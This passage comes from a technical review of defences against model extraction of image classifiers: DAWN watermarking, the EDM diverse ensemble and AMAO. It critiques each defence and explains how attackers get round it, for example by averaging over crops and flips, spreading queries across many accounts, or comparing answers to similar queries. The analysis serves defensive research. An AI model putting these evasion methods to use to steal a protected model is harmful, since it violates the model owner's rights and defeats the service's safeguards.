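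Grouping also weakens the proof of copying. The binomial formula treats every match as separate evidence. If 109 altered answers came from only 12 groups, and a model that matched one member of a group matched them all, the defender would have only 12 separate pieces of evidence. The probability that an unrelated model would match at least half is about 1 in 1,850 for 12 groups, compared with about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for 109 separate inputs. The defender could correct for this by counting groups instead of images, but would need a larger trigger set to reach the same confidence.

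Grouped watermarks might also be harder to remove from the copy, because a network should learn a wrong label for a whole cluster of similar images more easily than it memorises scattered errors. But grouping would harm honest clients. A camera that films one object for several seconds could get the wrong label in every frame, whereas the original DAWN would have mislabelled only an occasional one.

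### Why sharing answers between accounts does not help

An attacker with two accounts might send the same image from both and compare the answers. DAWN's hash depends only on the key and the input (or its mapping value), and the defender uses one key for all clients, so both accounts get the same answer even when it is false. Szyller and colleagues list this resistance to collusion among DAWN's properties.

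Giving each client a separate key would let an attacker with two accounts find false answers by comparing them, although it would also give each client its own pattern of errors and so let the defender see at once whose queries had produced a copy. At the rate used for MNIST-5L, the two accounts would disagree on about 0.85% of images. The attacker could discard those images or use a third account to outvote the false answer.

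Even with a single key, the defender can trace a copy to a client, because clients rarely send exactly the same images and so the altered answers saved for each client differ. This works less well when an attacker splits the queries among many accounts. If ten accounts had shared the 25,600 queries, each would have received about 11 altered answers. An unrelated model would match more than half of such a list about once in 3,400 tries, which is too often for a service that checks a suspect model against thousands of clients. The defender can recover the full strength of the evidence by combining the lists of accounts that seem to belong together, but must first identify those accounts. Including honest clients' lists would dilute the matches, since the attacker's model was not trained on those answers.

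Accounts in the campaign that Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A classifier using DAWN to alter 0.5% of its answers would have changed only three or four per account.

### Averaging over crops and flips

In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested eleven watermarking schemes, including DAWN, against many attacks meant to remove watermarks. They designed one attack, smooth retraining, specifically for DAWN. The attacker makes three random variations of each image, for example by cropping it or flipping it from left to right, and sends all three to the service. The attacker then trains the substitute on the average of the three answers.

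They ran DAWN with 1% and 2% of answers altered. At 1%, if DAWN decides separately for each of an image's three variations, about 3% of images will have at least one altered answer. When only one is altered, the two true answers outweigh it, and the substitute learns the right class. Two or more altered answers should occur for only about 15 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The service would have altered about 1,500 of its 150,000 answers, but the substitute would learn almost none of those 1,500.

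Lukas and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if the substitute no longer matched enough of the altered answers and its accuracy was within five percentage points of the target's. Their table gives these results for attacks that train a new model on DAWN's answers:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch on one answer per image | Watermark survived | Watermark removed |
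| The same, with a different network design | Watermark survived | Watermark removed |
| Retraining a network already trained on other images | Watermark survived | Watermark removed |
| Smooth retraining | Watermark removed | Watermark removed |

The paper contradicts itself about whether the third attack, transfer learning, removes DAWN's watermark on CIFAR-10. The table shows that the watermark survived, and one passage says that only smooth retraining removed it. Another passage says that transfer learning removed every scheme's watermark on that dataset.

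Smooth retraining should have failed if the mapping function had handled crops and flips as well as it handled small perturbations of digits. If two variations of an image with an altered answer each kept the image's mapping value 74% of the time, all three answers would be false in about 55% of cases (0.74²), and averaging them would keep the false label. Lukas and colleagues explain that the attack works because variations of an image with a false label will probably get the true one, which a mapping function is supposed to prevent. They mention the function when they describe DAWN, but the only setting they list for their experiments is the share of altered answers. Either they tested DAWN without the function, or it often gave crops and flips a different value from the original image. Both are plausible, the second because a flip moves almost every pixel and can easily change the features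 in a middle layer.

The ImageNet results have a different cause, because three of the four attacks sent each image only once and did not compare answers. DAWN would have altered at least 12,800 of the answers for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, but the substitutes evidently didn't learn the altered answers well enough. Perhaps a network trained for the usual time on so many images learns the general pattern but not isolated mistakes. If so, perfectly consistent answers would not have preserved the watermark, unless grouping similar images made the errors easier to learn.

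Lukas and colleagues also used a more lenient test for the watermark than a real dispute would allow. On CIFAR-10, they counted it as present if the substitute matched about 16% of the altered answers, a level that one unrelated model in twenty would reach. A defender who needed the substitute to match half of them would lose more often. But their attacker was unusually well equipped, with all of the target model's training images, though not the labels. The attackers described earlier started with only 100 or 1,000 images, and training a good substitute from scratch on CIFAR-10 took at least 20,000.

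An attacker with that many images could afford the extra queries. Yu and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent per query for Microsoft's service. At that price, smooth retraining would cost $150 on CIFAR-10 and $3,840 on ImageNet, three times as much as sending each image once. Lukas and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train an ImageNet model from scratch costs only $43.

Szyller and colleagues consider another attack that avoids comparing answers, called double extraction. The attacker copies the target model, then uses this first substitute to label a new set of images and trains a second substitute on them. The first substitute gives false answers mainly for the particular inputs it memorised, so it should label most of the new images truthfully, and the second substitute should have little chance to learn the watermark. The attacker needs no further queries to the service,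 but must find a second set of suitable images and may lose some accuracy with each copy.

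## Ensemble of Diverse Models: choosing which model answers

DAWN alters a few of one model's answers. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) proposes a defence that varies which model answers and leaves the answers unaltered. This defence, Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM), consists of several classifiers for the same task, five in the published experiments. A secret function of the input determines which classifier answers each query. The choice hardly matters for ordinary inputs, because all five classifiers are accurate on them. But the defender trains the classifiers to give different answers to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike their training data.

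Attackers send many out-of-distribution inputs because they rarely have the target model's training data. In one experiment, a KnockoffNets attacker tries to copy a classifier for 17 kinds of flower (the Flowers-17 dataset) by sending it photographs of rooms. An ordinary network gives similar rooms similar probabilities, and a pretrained substitute can learn enough from them to classify flowers with 69.85% accuracy. With EDM, two similar rooms may go to different models and get unrelated answers. A substitute trained on these inconsistent answers reaches only 30.15% accuracy.

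EDM degrades copies without marking them, so the defender needs no trigger set. Each answer is the unaltered output of one of the five models, so an attacker who wants to undo the defence has no single original answer to recover. The nearest equivalent is the average of all five models' answers.

### Training the models to disagree

The defender trains the five models together on labelled examples of the real task and unlabelled pictures of other things. The unlabelled pictures stand in for the attacker's queries, which the defender can't know in advance. Kariyappa and colleagues used handwritten Japanese characters for the digit and clothing classifiers, ImageNet for the flowers, and a huge web collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training minimises

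L = (1/N) · Σᵢ CE( fᵢ(x), y ) + λ · log Σ₍a<b₎ exp( CS( f_a(x̃), f_b(x̃) ) )

The first part is the average error of the N models on a labelled image x whose true class is y. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of a classifier's error, and fᵢ(x) is the list of probabilities from model i. The second part, the diversity loss, adds up how similar the answers from each pair of models are on an out-of-distribution image x̃. The weight λ sets how much disagreement counts relative to accuracy.

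CS is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of probabilities are identical and 0 when they have no class in common. Two models that answer (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) have a similarity of 0.99. If the second model answers (0.1, 0.9, 0) instead, the similarity drops to 0.22. Kariyappa and colleagues mainly want to reduce the similarity of the most alike pair, but the identity of that pair can change abruptly during training. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth approximation to the maximum. (They write that this loss can fall to zero. By their own formula it can't go below log 10, about 2.3, for the ten pairs in a set of five models, so they presumably mean the similarity.)

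Training the models to disagree on strange inputs only slightly reduces their accuracy on normal ones. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 94.83% for a single undefended model to 94.35%. However, on normal inputs the models are trained only to be right, not to agree when they are wrong. On CIFAR-100, where EDM is right 74.83% of the time, an honest client could well get different answers from different models for the same photograph.

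Most of EDM's protection on CIFAR-10 came from the diversity loss, which trains the models to disagree. Kariyappa and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ensemble, which switches between five models in the same way but is trained without that loss. The substitute reached 84.25% accuracy, almost as high as the 85.39% from an undefended model. Against EDM, it reached 68.50%.

The paper attributes the damage to the attacker's copy to switching between models, and assumes that an attacker who could reach the same model every time would get a good copy. That assumption may be wrong. If five models give five different answers to a picture of a room, at most one can match an undefended classifier's answer, so each model on its own may already yield a poor copy. Attacking a single member of the ensemble would have shown how much of the protection comes from switching.

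### Choosing a model with a secret classifier

The selection rule must often send different images to different models, or the attacker will see the smooth behaviour of just one. It must also send near-copies of an image to the same model. Otherwise the attacker can submit several near-copies, collect answers from most of the ensemble, and average them. The average changes smoothly from image to image, so a substitute model can learn from it.

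A cryptographic hash such as SHA-1 does the first job perfectly but fails at the second, because changing one pixel gives a new hash and so a new random choice among the five models. An attacker who sent five near-copies of an image would reach 3.4 different models on average, and would need about 11 to reach all five. Disagreements between the models' answers would also reveal the defence.

EDM uses a perceptual hash instead, a short code that should stay the same when an image changes slightly. Kariyappa and colleagues reasoned that a good classifier usually gives a photograph the same label after someone rotates or brightens it. They therefore trained a small extra network on a secret, unrelated task and used its label as the code. For colour photographs the task was to read house numbers, and for digits and clothing it was to read Japanese characters. The formulas are

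H(x) = m · c(x) + ⌊ m · (M · p(x) − 1) / (M − 1) ⌋

index = 1 + ( H(x) mod N )

Here c(x) is the secret classifier's top class, numbered from 0, and p(x) is the probability it gives that class. M is the number of secret classes, m is the number of parts into which the formula divides each class, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With M = 10 and m = 2, the formula divides each class at a probability of 0.55. This gives 20 possible codes, or four for each of the five models.

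Suppose the house-number reader labels a photograph of a frog "7" with probability 0.80. Then H = 2 × 7 + 1 = 15, the remainder after dividing by 5 is 0, and model 1 answers. A slightly darker copy that gets "7" with probability 0.70 also goes to model 1, but a copy with probability 0.50 gives H = 14 and goes to model 5. Splitting images by probability as well as label spreads them more evenly over the models, but it adds another boundary that a small change can cross, so Kariyappa and colleagues kept m low.

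Twenty codes make a much coarser summary than the string of bits that DAWN computes from a middle layer. EDM can use such a coarse summary because an honest client gets a good answer from any of the five models, whereas DAWN would give honest clients many false answers.

The choice of model depends only on the input, so exact repeats of a query get the same answer from any account until the defender retrains the models or the hash. An attacker who knew the secret network could work out which model would answer each query and collect training data from one model alone. The experiments used public datasets for the secret task, but Kariyappa and colleagues suggest that a real defender use a private dataset.

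Five models take about five times as much compute to train and storage to keep as one. Answering a single query takes only slightly more computation than with one model, since only one of the five runs and the hash network adds about 2.5% on CIFAR-10. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, points out that this advantage disappears when images arrive in batches. The ensemble's published code then runs every image through all five models.

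### How well the hash holds still

To test their hash, a secret classifier, Kariyappa and colleagues took 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and counted how often perturbed copies of each image went to each of the five models. They compared it with SHA-1 and with an older perceptual hash based on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image by its broad patterns of light and dark. A perfectly stable hash would send all copies of an image to one model, while SHA-1 should send about a fifth to each. Their hash sent more of the copies to a single model than either alternative did. They show the results as bar charts without percentages, and in the text they say only that most copies went to the same model.

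This test measures only stability, so a hash that sent every image to model 1 would get a perfect score without ever switching models. The spread across models also needed measuring, because there is no reason to expect a house-number classifier to divide images of frogs and lorries evenly among ten digits.

The reasoning behind the hash also has a gap. A classifier's label tends to survive small changes to the kind of picture it was trained on, but the secret network, trained on house numbers, is itself given out-of-distribution inputs such as frogs. Its top class may be much less steady on those inputs.

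### Averaging over transformed copies

Kariyappa and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knows the design but not the hash. Slightly changed copies of an image would probably all go to the same model, so this attacker makes large changes. The attacker creates five versions of each image by randomly rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing it and changing its brightness, contrast and colours. The substitute is then trained on the original image and the average of the five answers. Smooth retraining, which Lukas and colleagues designed to attack DAWN, also averages over transformed copies.

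Sending five versions of each of 50,000 images takes 250,000 queries. At the tenth of a cent per query that Yu and colleagues paid Microsoft, the cost would rise from $50 to $250. The table gives the substitute's accuracy in per cent. The last column is the share of the accuracy lost to EDM that averaging recovered.

| Target model | Undefended | EDM | EDM, averaged | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
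| MNIST | 90.18 | 51.34 | 72.00 | 53% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.76 | 15.28 | 15.02 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39 | 68.50 | 63.89 | none |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04 | 41.16 | 50.98 | 83% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.85 | 30.15 | 54.78 | 62% |

Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that averaging helps the attacker but still yields a less accurate copy than attacking an undefended model. The second part holds in every row, but averaging helped on only three of the five datasets. On CIFAR-100, the averaged copy is just two percentage points less accurate than a copy of the undefended model. It is about as accurate as a copy of the ordinary ensemble (50.44%), so averaging cancelled nearly all the protection the diversity loss had added. The same is true on Flowers-17, where both copies score 54.78%. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because the Flowers-17 accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 272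 photographs and each could easily be off by three points.

An attacker with a few labelled examples can also test the copies on them and choose whichever attack works better. EDM still lowers the accuracy of that attacker's copy by 15 to 20 points on four of the datasets. On one of the four, FashionMNIST, the copy was already too inaccurate to be much use even without EDM.

Other ways of strengthening the attack helped less. When Kariyappa and colleagues raised the query budget to 100,000, the substitute network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only to 44.60%, partly because the attacker ran out of new images. A larger substitute network reached 43.45%.

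According to the paper, averaging falls short for two reasons. Large changes to the picture can alter each model's output, so the average no longer applies to the original picture. The hash also sends most of the modified versions to the original model.

The second reason doesn't fit the results. Both CIFAR targets used a hash that recognises house numbers, and the attacker queried each target with the other's images, which are all small colour photographs. The hash should have been about equally stable for the two, yet averaging recovered 83% of the loss on CIFAR-100 and made things worse on CIFAR-10. The large recovery on CIFAR-100 would also be surprising if four in five versions had reached the same model, because that model would have dominated the average.

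It would be less surprising if averaging helped because the mean of the answers to several views is a better training label than a single answer, which may be true even when one model gives all the answers. Kariyappa and colleagues could have tested this by also running the averaging attack on an undefended model. They compared an averaged attack on EDM with a plain attack on the undefended model, so their results don't separate the effect of the transformations from the effect of the defence.

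*QUEEN* includes this missing comparison for CIFAR-10. On an undefended model, averaging over random rotations, shifts and similar changes cut the accuracy of a KnockoffNets substitute from 87.42% to 65.43%. The averaged attack on EDM reached 63.89%, so the transformations alone might explain why it failed on this dataset. But a second averaging method, S4L, lowered the substitute's accuracy only slightly, to 86.17%.

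In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) also found that averaging can have little effect on the substitute's accuracy. When they used it against a CIFAR-10 model protected by DAWN, the substitute's accuracy fell only from 85.44% to 85.06%, while the watermark's success rate fell from 49% to 6%. The loss of accuracy evidently depends on the details of the transformations. Against EDM, the attacker has to change a query enough to switch models but not enough to change each model's answer. Kariyappa and colleagues tried only one set of transformations, so their result is weak evidence that no averaging attack would work against EDM on CIFAR-10.

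Averaging may have failed on FashionMNIST for a different reason. If each of the five models assigns all its probability to a different class, the average gives each of those classes 0.2. Even an attacker who reached every model without distorting the image would learn very little from that average. Averaging helps the attacker only where the models still partly agree, which depends on how well their training to disagree carries over to the attacker's images.

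Kariyappa and colleagues add that a stream of modified images could trigger a detector such as PRADA, but PRADA compares images pixel by pixel, so rotated or recoloured copies can appear unrelated.

### When the queries resemble the real task

EDM protects a model only if the attacker's queries are clearly different from the model's training data. In the MNIST row of the table, the attacker sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier. *Isolation and Induction* repeated the experiment with handwritten letters, and EDM barely lowered the substitute's accuracy, from 99.39% to 98.90%. Letters and digits have similar strokes, so the five models probably gave matching answers for most of the letters. An attacker who knows what a service does can often find data this similar to its training data.

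In the same rerun, EDM also gave less protection on the two CIFAR datasets, lowering the substitute's accuracy by about seven points on each, compared with 17 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100 in the original paper. The rerun used different networks and a different set of images to train the models to disagree. Kariyappa and colleagues had used Tiny Images, which contains both CIFAR datasets, so unless they removed the overlap, they trained their models to disagree on some of the attacker's actual queries. On FashionMNIST, though, EDM cut the substitute's accuracy from 71.58% to 21.42% in the rerun.

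Attackers can also generate their own queries. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) describes an attack that trains a network to generate images and improves it as the substitute learns. Starting from computer-drawn shapes and receiving only hard labels, the attack used about 8 million queries to train a substitute with 84.51% accuracy, copying a CIFAR-10 model with 95.59%. The target was undefended, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work against EDM.

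Queries from seed augmentation stay close to real examples, on which the five models mostly agree. On clothing, EDM lowered the accuracy of JBDA's substitute from 73.28% to 72.34%, while the random-target version's rose from 73.27% to 74.17%. EDM had more effect on digits, where it cut JBDA's accuracy from 88.48% to 79.04% and the random-target version's from 89.82% to 73.08%. On the three colour datasets, neither attack got above 26% in Kariyappa and colleagues' tests even without a defence, so EDM had little room to lower their accuracy.

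The hash makes this weakness worse. If it works as intended, it sends a seed and most of its descendants to the same model. The attacker then gets smooth, consistent answers within the small region each such family explores, and the jumps occur mainly between families. A hash that resists averaging better will therefore also give seed augmentation more consistent answers to train on.

In *Isolation and Induction*, an attacker used 150 seeds and six rounds of JBDA to copy the digit classifier. The copy reached 73.00% accuracy without a defence and 79.34% with EDM. A copy of the clothing classifier reached 71.09% without a defence and 70.08% with EDM.

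## AMAO: recording altered answers and repeating them

Jiang and colleagues propose AMAO, a defence designed to answer similar queries consistently, whereas EDM's hash gives consistent answers to seed-augmentation queries only as a side effect. They argue that an attacker with few genuine examples has to generate similar queries from them, and will notice if the answers differ. AMAO therefore records each answer it alters and repeats the false answer when a similar query arrives later.

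The first of the defence's four phases is adversarial training, in which the defender also trains the target model on correctly labelled images built to fool it. An attacker then needs more queries to produce images that cross a class boundary. Adversarial training may achieve little on its own. Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, tested it in a later framework with the same four phases. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of JBDA-TR's copies by at most about four percentage points, and in one of eight cases the copy became slightly more accurate.

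The second phase flags suspicious accounts, and the third alters some of their answers. In the fourth, the defender uses the altered answers as a trigger set to test whether a model is a copy. The defender keeps a separate list of altered answers for each flagged account and treats a model as a copy if it repeats more than a fixed share of any one list. AMAO's false answer is always the class to which the target model assigns the lowest probability, so an unrelated model should almost never give it. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained without altered answers repeated almost none of them.

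### Flagging an account

AMAO assumes that the target model is less confident about an attacker's queries than about ordinary ones. It measures confidence as

TMSP(x) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

where zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i. The temperature T, when greater than 1, evens out the probabilities and so counteracts the model's overconfidence about images built to fool it. If the result is no higher than a threshold λ, the query counts as malicious. AMAO flags an account when too large a share of its queries are malicious, and Jiang and colleagues recommend judging an account on more than about 50 queries.

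In their example, the detector is 80% accurate and the limit is 10% malicious queries. To stay within the limit, an attacker must send seven ordinary queries for every malicious one, since 80% of one-eighth is 10%. This assumes the detector never marks an ordinary query as malicious.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that AMAO's detector is 69.9% to 93.8% accurate, depending on the dataset and attack. They also give F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms. If their tests used equal numbers of ordinary and malicious images, the two measures imply that the detector marks about 20% of ordinary clothing pictures as malicious. A 10% limit would then flag nearly every honest client of a clothing classifier. A limit above 20% would avoid this but make it easier for attackers to hide.

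AMAO would harm a wrongly flagged client more than DAWN would, because it gives flagged accounts at least one false answer in 16, while DAWN gives all clients about one in 200.

### Altering one answer in 16

AMAO divides a flagged account's queries into groups of 16 and alters one answer in each. Jiang and colleagues also tried altering one answer in every 8 and one in every 32, and reached the same conclusions. They think it is best to alter the answer with the largest gap between its highest and lowest class probabilities, because swapping those two probabilities misleads the substitute model most.

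The service has to answer each query before it sees the next, so it can't compare all 16 gaps first. AMAO uses a rule from optimal stopping theory, the study of when to stop waiting for a better option. It lets the first r − 1 queries pass, then alters the first answer whose gap is larger than all of theirs. If no later gap is larger, it alters the last answer in the group. The probability that this rule finds the largest gap among M queries is

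P(r) = (r − 1)/M · Σ 1/(i − 1), summed over i from r to M

Each query i has a 1/M chance of having the largest gap. AMAO reaches it without stopping earlier only if the largest of the previous i − 1 gaps was among the first r − 1, which has probability (r − 1)/(i − 1). For large M, the best r is about M/e, where e is about 2.718. With M = 16, r is about 6, so AMAO lets the first five queries pass and finds the largest gap about 39% of the time. In another 31% of groups, the largest gap is among those first five, and AMAO alters the sixteenth answer however small its gap.

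Preferring confident answers makes the alterations easier to notice, because an abrupt change from one confident answer to another doesn't look like a class boundary. AMAO therefore relies heavily on repeating the false answer for near-copies of the query.

An attacker who knows the rule could also exploit it. Generated queries tend to get low confidence, so a clear photograph sent sixth in a group would usually have a larger gap than the first five queries. AMAO would then alter the answer for the photograph and leave the other 15 answers true. The attacker would need a new photograph for each group and would have to work out where the groups begin, but a wrong label on a clear photograph would help with that.

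### Computing the hash

AMAO uses pHash, a perceptual hash based on the discrete cosine transform (DCT), to decide whether two images are similar. Kariyappa and colleagues compared this older kind of hash with their secret classifier.

1. Shrink the image, usually to 32 × 32 pixels, as both *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection, and *PhishSnap* (2025), which presents a detector of fake web pages, do.
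2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Apply the DCT, which describes the picture as a sum of 1,024 wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail.
4. Keep the 8 × 8 block of numbers for the broadest patterns.
5. Compute the mean of these 64 numbers.
6. Write 1 for each number above the mean and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 bits.

For a 32 × 32 image, step 3 computes

F(u, v) = c(u) · c(v) · Σ p(x, y) · cos( π(2x + 1)u / 64 ) · cos( π(2y + 1)v / 64 )

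where p(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, and the sum runs over all pixels. The numbers u and v set how many times the pattern changes between light and dark across and down the image. The scaling factor c is √(1/32) for u or v equal to 0 and √(2/32) otherwise.

The hash is stable under small changes because it drops fine detail and keeps only whether each of the 64 numbers is above the mean. A JBDA step of 0.1 moves every pixel by about 25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. If the directions of these changes were random, each DCT number would also typically move by about 25. For a handwritten digit, the numbers in the 8 × 8 block are typically in the hundreds, so most bits would stay the same.

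The mean depends heavily on F(0, 0), which measures overall brightness and is usually far larger than the other 63 numbers. For a picture with an average brightness of 128, F(0, 0) is 32 × 128 = 4,096, which raises the mean by 64. Brightening the picture by 20 levels raises the mean by another 10 and changes every bit whose number lies between the old and new means. *MONET* avoids this problem by using the median instead.

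### Setting the similarity threshold

AMAO treats two images as similar if the Hamming distance between their hashes, which is the number of bits that differ, is within a set limit. Jiang and colleagues choose the limit the same way they tune their detector, by collecting a small set of examples and finding the value that best separates similar images from dissimilar ones. With this limit, they report high accuracy in recognising images generated from a recorded one, whether the attacker uses JBDA-TR, Cloudleak or ordinary augmentation.

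But accuracy on pairs can be misleading, because the service compares each query with every recorded image. An attacker who sends 100,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 model would leave about 6,250 recorded answers. If one unrelated pair in a thousand matched by mistake, a new image would match about six of those records on average.

Distances for ordinary photographs show how hard it is to choose the limit. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs of unrelated photographs from the website Flickr. With a 64-bit pHash, an average of 31.4 bits differed, with a standard deviation of 4.2. When they cropped 5% from each side of a photograph, its hash differed from the original's by 10.8 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. If both sets of distances follow bell curves, different limits would have roughly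 these effects:

| Bits allowed to differ | Cropped copies recognised | Unrelated pairs that match | Chance of matching any of 6,250 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | half | 1 in 3 million | 0.2% |
| 16 | 94% | 1 in 5,000 | 70% |
| 20 | over 99% | 1 in 200 | almost 100% |

A limit of 10 bits would miss half of these modest crops. A limit of 16 would catch most of them, but 70% of unrelated images would get a false answer recorded for another image. A defender could estimate the rate of false matches by assuming that the bits of unrelated images are independent, as *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) does for a different hash. For pHash at a limit of 16 bits, this would give an estimate of one match in 26,000 pairs, about a fifth of the actual rate.

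Simple pictures are more likely to have similar hashes even when they are unrelated. *MONET* found unrelated images whose hashes differed by a single bit, including a shoe and a memory card that were both centred on white backgrounds. The clothing pictures in FashionMNIST are also centred on plain backgrounds. Honest clients whom AMAO has wrongly flagged can therefore get false answers recorded during someone else's attack.

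### Rotations, crops and flips

Jiang and colleagues say that DAWN's mapping function handles small perturbations but not the larger changes made by ordinary augmentation, such as rotating or cropping an image. They report no test of the function on such changes. Their criticism is reasonable, because Szyller and colleagues tested the function only on small perturbations, but there is little direct evidence for it. Lukas and colleagues removed DAWN's watermark by smooth retraining with crops and flips, but they may have run DAWN without the mapping function.

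pHash has some of the same weaknesses. McKeown and Buchanan found that a photograph and its mirror image differed by 31.4 bits on average, the same as two unrelated photographs. The mathematics explains why. Mirroring a picture reverses the sign of every DCT number with an odd frequency in that direction, which is 32 of the 64 numbers. With a cut-off near zero, about half the bits change.

Rotation also defeats this kind of hash. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested PDQ, Facebook's longer DCT-based hash, and found that its performance fell sharply once the rotation exceeded about 5 degrees. Cropping less than 5% of the image pushed the distance between hashes past the testers' limit. PDQ can compute hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of a picture, but comparing all of them takes longer and produces more false matches.

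*MONET* adds a second check with SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise edited copies, because pHash misses flips, large crops and colour shifts. After the pHash check, SSCD found another 5.22 million duplicates. SSCD makes different mistakes from pHash, such as treating two charts with the same design but different data as copies. AMAO has no second check, so its high accuracy on augmented images probably depended on the changes being mild or the matching limit being generous.

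### The tests against informed attackers

Jiang and colleagues compared AMAO with three earlier defences, each altering one answer in 16. AMAO reduced the copies' accuracy more than DAWN did with hard labels, and more than the other two did with soft labels. The target model had also gone through adversarial training, so the results favour AMAO as a whole but don't isolate the effect of how it chooses and repeats false answers.

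They also tested AMAO against D-DAE, an attack that detects altered answers and uses generative models to restore the originals. D-DAE weakened the defences to some extent, but AMAO still did better than the others. As they describe it, D-DAE doesn't compare answers to similar queries, so the result is little evidence that AMAO's record works.

For attackers who compare answers, the AMAO paper reports only how well the hash recognises related images. It does not test an attack that sends pairs of similar queries, discards those whose answers disagree, and trains a copy of the model on the rest. Such an attack would exploit two gaps in the published procedure that a better hash would not close.

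### When the true answer comes first

AMAO records altered answers but not true ones. Suppose a flagged attacker sends a picture and gets the true answer "cat". The attacker then sends a near-copy, which AMAO happens to select for alteration, and gets "truck". AMAO has no record of the first answer, so nothing stops it from giving a contradictory one.

If the attacker sends the original picture again, the hash matches it to the recorded near-copy and the service returns "truck". The same image has received two different answers, so AMAO doesn't guarantee consistency even for exact repeats. DAWN guarantees that exact repeats get the same answer, with or without its mapping function, as long as the defender keeps the same key and model.

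Seed augmentation makes this order of events common. In the six-round JBDA attack, 100 seeds grow into 6,400 queries, or 400 groups of 16. Suppose AMAO has flagged the account from the start and the hash recognises every member of a seed's family. For each group, AMAO then adds a false answer to one of the 100 families, more or less at random. The chance that a family receives no false answer is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. AMAO would alter answers for only about six families while the attacker was sending the seeds. About 92 others would begin with true answers and later switch to false ones.

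Once a family had switched, every later member would get the false answer. About three-quarters of all answers would then be false, unless repeats count towards the one in 16. Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether they do. This may help explain why AMAO worked better against JBDA-TR and Cloudleak than against KnockoffNets, whose images have no families. But an attacker who knew the correct labels of the seeds would soon notice that something was wrong.

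The defender could fix the order problem by recording every answer and checking the record before altering a new answer. At eight bytes per 64-bit hash, 16 million queries would need only 128 megabytes, plus space for the answers. But each family would then keep the answer its seed received, and only about six families in 100 would get false answers, so the fix would remove most of the damage to the copy along with the inconsistency.

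### When a second account asks

AMAO alters answers only for flagged accounts, so an attacker can still find the false answers by repeating the queries from a new account. Jiang and colleagues mention this way of evading a defence, but their record of altered answers applies only to malicious users. The record makes an attacker less likely to become suspicious, but it doesn't stop them from comparing answers across accounts.

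New accounts reliably get true answers because AMAO needs more than about 50 queries to judge an account. An attacker could skip the comparison and send all 6,400 queries from 128 accounts, 50 from each, without receiving any altered answers. A 100,000-query attack would take 2,000 accounts, far fewer than in the campaign Anthropic reported. Jiang and colleagues say that colluding accounts don't weaken their detector because it examines each query separately, but AMAO still uses each account's history to decide whether to alter answers.

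Applying the record to all accounts would remove the difference, but honest clients would then get the false answers too. If the record also stored true answers for everyone, an attacker could send the 100 seeds from two new accounts and get 100 true answers. The record would then repeat those answers for the seeds' descendants, giving the attacker a nearly clean set of training data.

### A record compared with a keyed rule

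DAWN computes its decision from a key and the input, while AMAO looks for a similar image in its record. Each method has its own advantages:

| | DAWN with its mapping function | AMAO as published |
|---|---|---|
| Memory needed to answer | The key and the feature medians | A hash and an answer for every altered query |
| Work for each query | Compute features and one keyed hash | Compute a pHash and compare it with the record |
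| Order of queries | Makes no difference | Can change the answer |
| Different accounts | Same answer | Different answers if only one is flagged |
| False answers for honest clients | A small share for everyone | None unless flagged, then at least one in 16 |

Neither method needs much memory or computation for one attacker. Comparing a query with 6,250 short hashes is much less work than running a neural network, and Jiang and colleagues describe the overhead of pHash as negligible. Both defenders also have to save the altered queries themselves to prove copying later. The keyed rule would be simpler for a large service because each server can apply it independently. With AMAO, the servers must share new records quickly, or two near-copies that reach different servers at the same moment may get different answers.

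The record's main advantage over a keyed rule is that it can tolerate a few changed bits. McKeown and Buchanan found that only 0.043% of photographs kept exactly the same pHash after a 5% crop from each side. A keyed rule based on pHash would therefore make a new decision for nearly every cropped copy, while a record with a limit of 16 bits would match about 94% of them. Even saving a photograph as a low-quality JPEG changed at least one bit in 16% of cases.

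Unlike DAWN's feature summary, AMAO's record also still works after the target model is updated, because pHash depends only on the image. AMAO can therefore keep repeating its old false answers to flagged accounts, though the new model may change some of the true answers.

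## What a rule for treating similar inputs alike can and cannot guarantee

Szyller, Kariyappa, Jiang and their colleagues all designed rules that treat similar queries alike, but how much such a rule protects depends on which changes it covers and how often. Write f(x) for the value a rule gives an input x, such as DAWN's string of bits or the number of the model that answers in EDM. A defender could try to offer any of these consistency guarantees:

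- Exact repeats: f(x) is the same every time anyone sends x.
- Most small changes: if δ is a random change drawn from a stated distribution, f(x + δ) = f(x) with probability at least 1 − η, where η is a small number.
- Every change up to size r: f(x + δ) = f(x) for every input x and every change δ whose length ‖δ‖ is at most r.

A keyed hash of the raw image guarantees consistency only for exact repeats. With its mapping function, DAWN kept the same value and prediction for 74% to 93% of perturbed copies, which is evidence of consistency for most small changes. But an attacker doesn't have to draw changes from the distribution the defender tested. A guarantee for every change up to size r would solve this problem, but no useful rule can provide one.

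### Why every useful rule has edges

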